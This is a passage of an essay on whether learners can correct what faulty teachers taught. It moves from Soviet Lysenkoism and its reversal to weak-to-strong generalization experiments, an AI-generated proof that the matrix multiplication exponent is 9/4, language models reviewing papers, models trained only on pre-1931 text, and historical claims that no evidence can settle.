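A family of 12 should have nine such plants on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5. Families with seven or eleven are common, and only about 26% have exactly nine. Kolmogorov showed that Ermolaeva's families varied about as much as this formula predicts, so her Soviet data supported Mendel. Lysenko answered that biologists had no interest in such calculations.

Genetics survived because some people kept working on it. Iosif Rapoport, who had defended genetics at the 1948 meeting, refused to recant and lost his post. He worked in geology until 1957, when the chemist Nikolai Semenov gave him a laboratory. In 1955, two years after Stalin's death, about 300 scientists signed a letter to the Central Committee against Lysenko. Physicists could protect geneticists because the state needed nuclear weapons and needed to know how radiation affects heredity. Igor Kurchatov,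 who had led the bomb project, opened a department for this work at his own institute in 1958.

Some students also gained this knowledge. In the mid-1950s two daughters of the mathematician Alexei Lyapunov, both studying biology in Moscow, held a circle at home where geneticists gave lectures that their university did not offer. In Leningrad, Mikhail Lobashev published a genetics textbook in 1963, while Lysenko was still powerful. Farming also supplied evidence. American farmers were getting large harvests from hybrid maize, which breeders made by crossing inbred lines. Lysenko had opposed this method.

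### What changed after 1964

Party leaders removed Nikita Khrushchev, Lysenko's protector, in October 1964, mostly for reasons unrelated to genetics. Early in 1965 Lysenko lost the directorship of the Institute of Genetics. The Academy of Sciences sent a commission to his experimental farm, where he claimed to have bred cows whose descendants also gave rich milk. The commission found that the farm had fed its cows unusually well and got rid of poor ones, and that milk yields had fallen. A new school textbook of general biology, which included genetics, came out in 1966.

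The case for genes was as strong in September 1964 as it was six months later, but by then teachers could present it without risking their careers. Scientists like Rapoport had never accepted Lysenko's biology, so they had no false belief to correct. Their students, and the many teachers who had trained after 1948, had to unlearn it.

The political change could not have done this alone, because a new leadership might have replaced one doctrine with another. A schoolteacher in 1966 might reasonably have wondered why she should believe the ministry this time. The Japanese pupils who inked out their textbooks had the same problem. But the teacher could check by crossing two varieties of pea and counting the offspring, and the country still had geneticists who could tell her what to count.

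### Can a student model outperform a faulty teacher?

A pupil who copied Lysenko's lessons perfectly would have copied every error in them. Language models trained on a weaker model's answers do not always copy so faithfully. In an early experiment, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained a small model on a task and had it answer new questions, some of them wrongly. They then fine-tuned a much larger model on these answers. For comparison, they also trained the large model on the correct answers, and measured

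performance gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (score after correct training − teacher's score).

If the teacher gets 60% of the questions right, the student gets 75%, and the same large model gets 90% when trained on correct answers, the student has recovered half of the gap between 60% and 90%. A student that copied the teacher exactly would get 60% and recover none of it.

On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its teacher was about as capable as GPT-2, a model from 2019. On chess puzzles, students of the weakest teachers recovered almost nothing, but students closer in ability to their teachers could recover more than 40%. When predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%.

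The students did copy many errors. They agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right. When the teacher was much weaker, a student often improved at first and then got worse as it learned the teacher's mistakes. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points on the language tasks, but finding that moment requires the correct answers. Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones. Rewarding the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the teacher's, also helped. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the share recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%.

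This is less impressive than a learner surpassing all its teachers, because GPT-4 had already been trained on a huge amount of text by people who knew the answers. The small model's labels may mainly have brought out abilities GPT-4 already had. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4's pretraining may make the problem artificially easy.

Later theory describes the limits of this improvement. According to *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026), a student can filter out random variation in its teacher's answers, but it is limited by what the teacher is structurally unable to represent. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) proves that a student that imitates its teacher perfectly has exactly the teacher's error. In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun (2025) found that when data are plentiful, the student corrects wrong labels early in training but can lose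 the benefit if training goes on too long. These analyses use much simpler systems than a chatbot, but they agree with the older results on noisy examples, in which random mistakes do far less harm than deliberately chosen ones.

*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) points out that most explanations of weak-to-strong generalization assume the student has some advantage, such as greater capacity or an early end to training. It studies a student that has the same capacity as its teacher and trains until it fits every label. With a limited number of examples, this student still can't reproduce the teacher exactly, so it may not learn some of the teacher's errors.

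AI systems have since found much better training methods. In Wen, Qiu and colleagues' *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, two people spent seven days adjusting earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap on a test of which chatbot answers people prefer. Nine agents running Anthropic's Claude recovered 97% in five days, for about $18,000. One of their methods, which reached 93%, gave more weight to a teacher's label when a probe of the student's internal activity agreed with it. This kind of probe requires "yes" and "no" to have opposite truth values.

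The best method also worked on mathematics and programming problems, while another worked only on mathematics. When the researchers tried a third method on a commercial-scale model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Unlike a misled learner, the agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that held the correct answers and returned a score. The student model never saw those answers, but the agents used the scores to choose how to train it.

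### A proof against the experts' expectation

In mathematics, a learner can go beyond its teachers without a server that knows the answer. A recent example concerns matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Multiplying two matrices with n rows and n columns by the school method takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs only about n^2.81 operations. The exponent of matrix multiplication, written ω (omega), is the smallest power of n that any method can approach (Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*). It can't be below 2, because the answer has n² entries. By 2024 researchers had shown that it was at most about 2.371, and many expected it to be 2.

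Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues expressing "extreme confidence" that ω was 2, although he saw no strong argument for it. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that ω is at most 9/4. Other researchers soon found their own versions. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) showed how to construct the method explicitly. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) extended the result from complex numbers to every field, meaning any number system where one can add, subtract, multiply and divide.

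In November, OpenAI's AI-generated work proved that no method can do better, so ω is exactly 9/4. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, n² is 100 million and n^2.25 is a billion. By the new theorem, any method of multiplying two such matrices needs at least half a billion multiplications or divisions.

The proof assumes that a faster method exists. Such a method could repeatedly compress a kind of network that tests whether all the words in a list are different. Enough rounds of compression would make these networks smaller than another theorem allows, so the faster method cannot exist.

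A model that repeated what experts expected would have said 2. But mathematical writing also contains definitions and theorems, and a proof relies only on those, not on how many people expected 2. The program Lean checks each step of a proof against fixed rules of logic. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) reports rebuilding the Lean proof and running it successfully through two separate checkers.

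Researchers knew that 2 was a conjecture and might be wrong, so the proof corrected an expectation rather than something taught as fact. The result still surprised people who follow the subject closely. The computer scientist Bill Gasarch, in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), writes that he had thought 9/4 might be the best possible but had never considered that anyone would prove it. He adds that the proof leaves open the matching question for circuits that work on single bits.

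Proof can also expose a false lesson. Krestnikov's experiments included the false rule a(b + c) = ab + c, which makes 2 × (3 + 1) equal 7 and 2 × (1 + 3) equal 5. Since 3 + 1 and 1 + 3 are the same number, the rule contradicts ordinary addition, and a pupil can discover this on her own. The contradiction alone doesn't show which lesson is wrong, but she can test the rule by counting two rows of four beans, which gives 8 rather than 7 or 5.

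### Finding errors in published papers

Outside mathematics, a learner who wants to check what it was taught usually starts with what others have published. Language models may help by finding errors in published work. For *ReviewerGPT?* (2023), researchers wrote 13 short computer science papers, each with one deliberate error. Models found the error in seven of them, according to *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025).

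Tests have since become larger and more realistic. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao, Payan and a colleague, 2025) inserted errors into real peer-reviewed papers, each undermining one of the paper's main claims. In each of the 713 resulting test cases, a model has to locate the error. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports impressive results from the leading reasoning models of the time on complete papers. It also recommends testing on papers published after a model's training ended, since the model might otherwise have read about the problem.

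A useful checker must also avoid flagging sound papers. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) gave three openly available models the full text of articles from eight journals and asked whether they contained "clear errors". All three models flagged most of the articles. One flagged almost every article, and another flagged over 90% of the articles in six of the journals.

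Some invented numbers show why that makes a verdict nearly useless. Suppose that 5% of papers have a serious error, and that a model reports one in 95% of the flawed papers and 90% of the sound ones. The chance that a reported paper really is flawed is then

(0.05 × 0.95) / (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.90) ≈ 5.3%,

hardly more than before anyone asked. Many published papers do contain small mistakes, so the three models weren't necessarily wrong each time, and stronger models may be more selective. But even a perfect reader of papers would have a blind spot. It could notice that a conclusion doesn't follow from the data, as Kolmogorov did, but if a laboratory had invented a set of plausible measurements, the paper might contain nothing to notice.

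### Models that have read only old books

Today's models are poor subjects for testing whether a model trained on the science of its day could discover what its teachers had wrong. They have already read about the later discoveries, so a model that seems to rediscover something may only be remembering it. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested whether a model with 20 billion weights could tell which of two rival proposals was a true reinterpretation of the existing theory, as Einstein's relativity was. The model chose correctly 87% of the time when the text named the historical episode, but only 48% of the time, no better than guessing, when the researchers disguised the names. Relativity was an exception, probably because the model recognised its formula.

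Asking a modern model to pretend it lives in the past doesn't reliably keep later ideas out of its writing. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found the results unconvincing and concluded that only training on old text guarantees their absence. Its example, a model trained on books from 1880 to 1914, produced text that was less fluent and coherent than real writing of the period.

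A much larger example is talkie, a model with 13 billion weights that Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained on English text from before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). They measured the probability it assigned to short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events. It assigned lower probabilities to descriptions of events after 1930, especially events in the 1950s and 1960s.

They also tested whether models trained on such text could write computer programs after seeing a few examples. These models did far worse than similar ones trained on the web, though larger ones did slightly better. All their correct programs were either a single simple line or a small change to an example. One model was given a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. This was a small step, but the model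 could not have learned what to write in Python from a book from 1930.

Levine and colleagues propose testing whether such models can arrive at later inventions, such as the helicopter Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935 or Alan Turing's theoretical computer of 1936, but they report no results yet. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes a model trained on text from before 1900, then rewarded for reasoning about observations that the physics in that text couldn't explain, such as radioactive decay. It scored 0.58 on its developers' physics test, and a later version did better. But the developers had chosen the puzzling observations and told the model that something was wrong, whereas physicists in 1900 had to find out for themselves which oddities mattered.

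Text from after the cutoff also tends to get into the training data, because an old book may have a modern introduction or a library may have recorded the wrong date. Talkie had learned some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. A model may find later events harder to predict, but this doesn't prove that its training text stopped at the cutoff. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a model trained on Chinese texts from before 1840. Accounts of later years were harder for it to predict, but the same was true of other models of older Chinese, whether or not their training text stopped at 1840. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) adds a set of 2,344 questions about historical events. A correct answer about an event after the cutoff suggests that later text leaked in.

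Even a perfectly clean model, however intelligent, could not correct some errors by reasoning alone. In 1923 the American zoologist Theophilus Painter reported that humans have 48 chromosomes. A model trained on text up to 1930 could read this figure and might notice that another biologist had counted 47, but it could not deduce the correct number, 46, from that text. Someone would have to look at more cells. The model could at most suggest doing so, and it would first need a reason to doubt the number.

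### What no check can reach

Records can correct a false account of history, as examining cells corrected the chromosome count. In 1943, German forces announced they had found mass graves of Polish officers at Katyn, in western Russia. For decades, Soviet officials said that German troops had shot them in 1941. Letters and diaries found on the bodies stopped in the spring of 1940, when the officers were Soviet prisoners. In 1992, the Russian government released the Soviet leadership's March 1940 order to shoot them.

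This was partly luck. The killers had used German ammunition, which wrongly suggested that Germans were responsible. If they had also emptied the victims' pockets, and an official had later burned the order, a pupil comparing the two accounts would have had much less evidence to judge them by.

Some events leave no evidence that a learner could use to check what it was taught. Suppose a teacher says that the neighbouring country's soldiers fired the first shot of a border war, but nobody wrote anything down that night and no witness survived. If the guns, graves and ruins would look the same whoever fired first, studying them gives the pupil no reason to think the claim more or less likely. A model that proves theorems can't work out the answer either, because it has no premises from which the answer follows. The same is often true of claims about what a dead leader privately intended, or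 that the neighbour would have invaded if the pupil's country had not done so first.

The pupil can still check some of what the teacher says. If he has lied about things she can verify, such as the date a town fell, she should stop trusting his account of who fired the first shot. She still won't know who did, and the neighbour may be guilty. A ministry that understands this will lie only where no records exist and stay accurate about everything else.

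A claim that cannot be tested today may become testable later, if the evidence survives. Nobody in 1940 could have identified a body from its DNA, but investigators now do so routinely.
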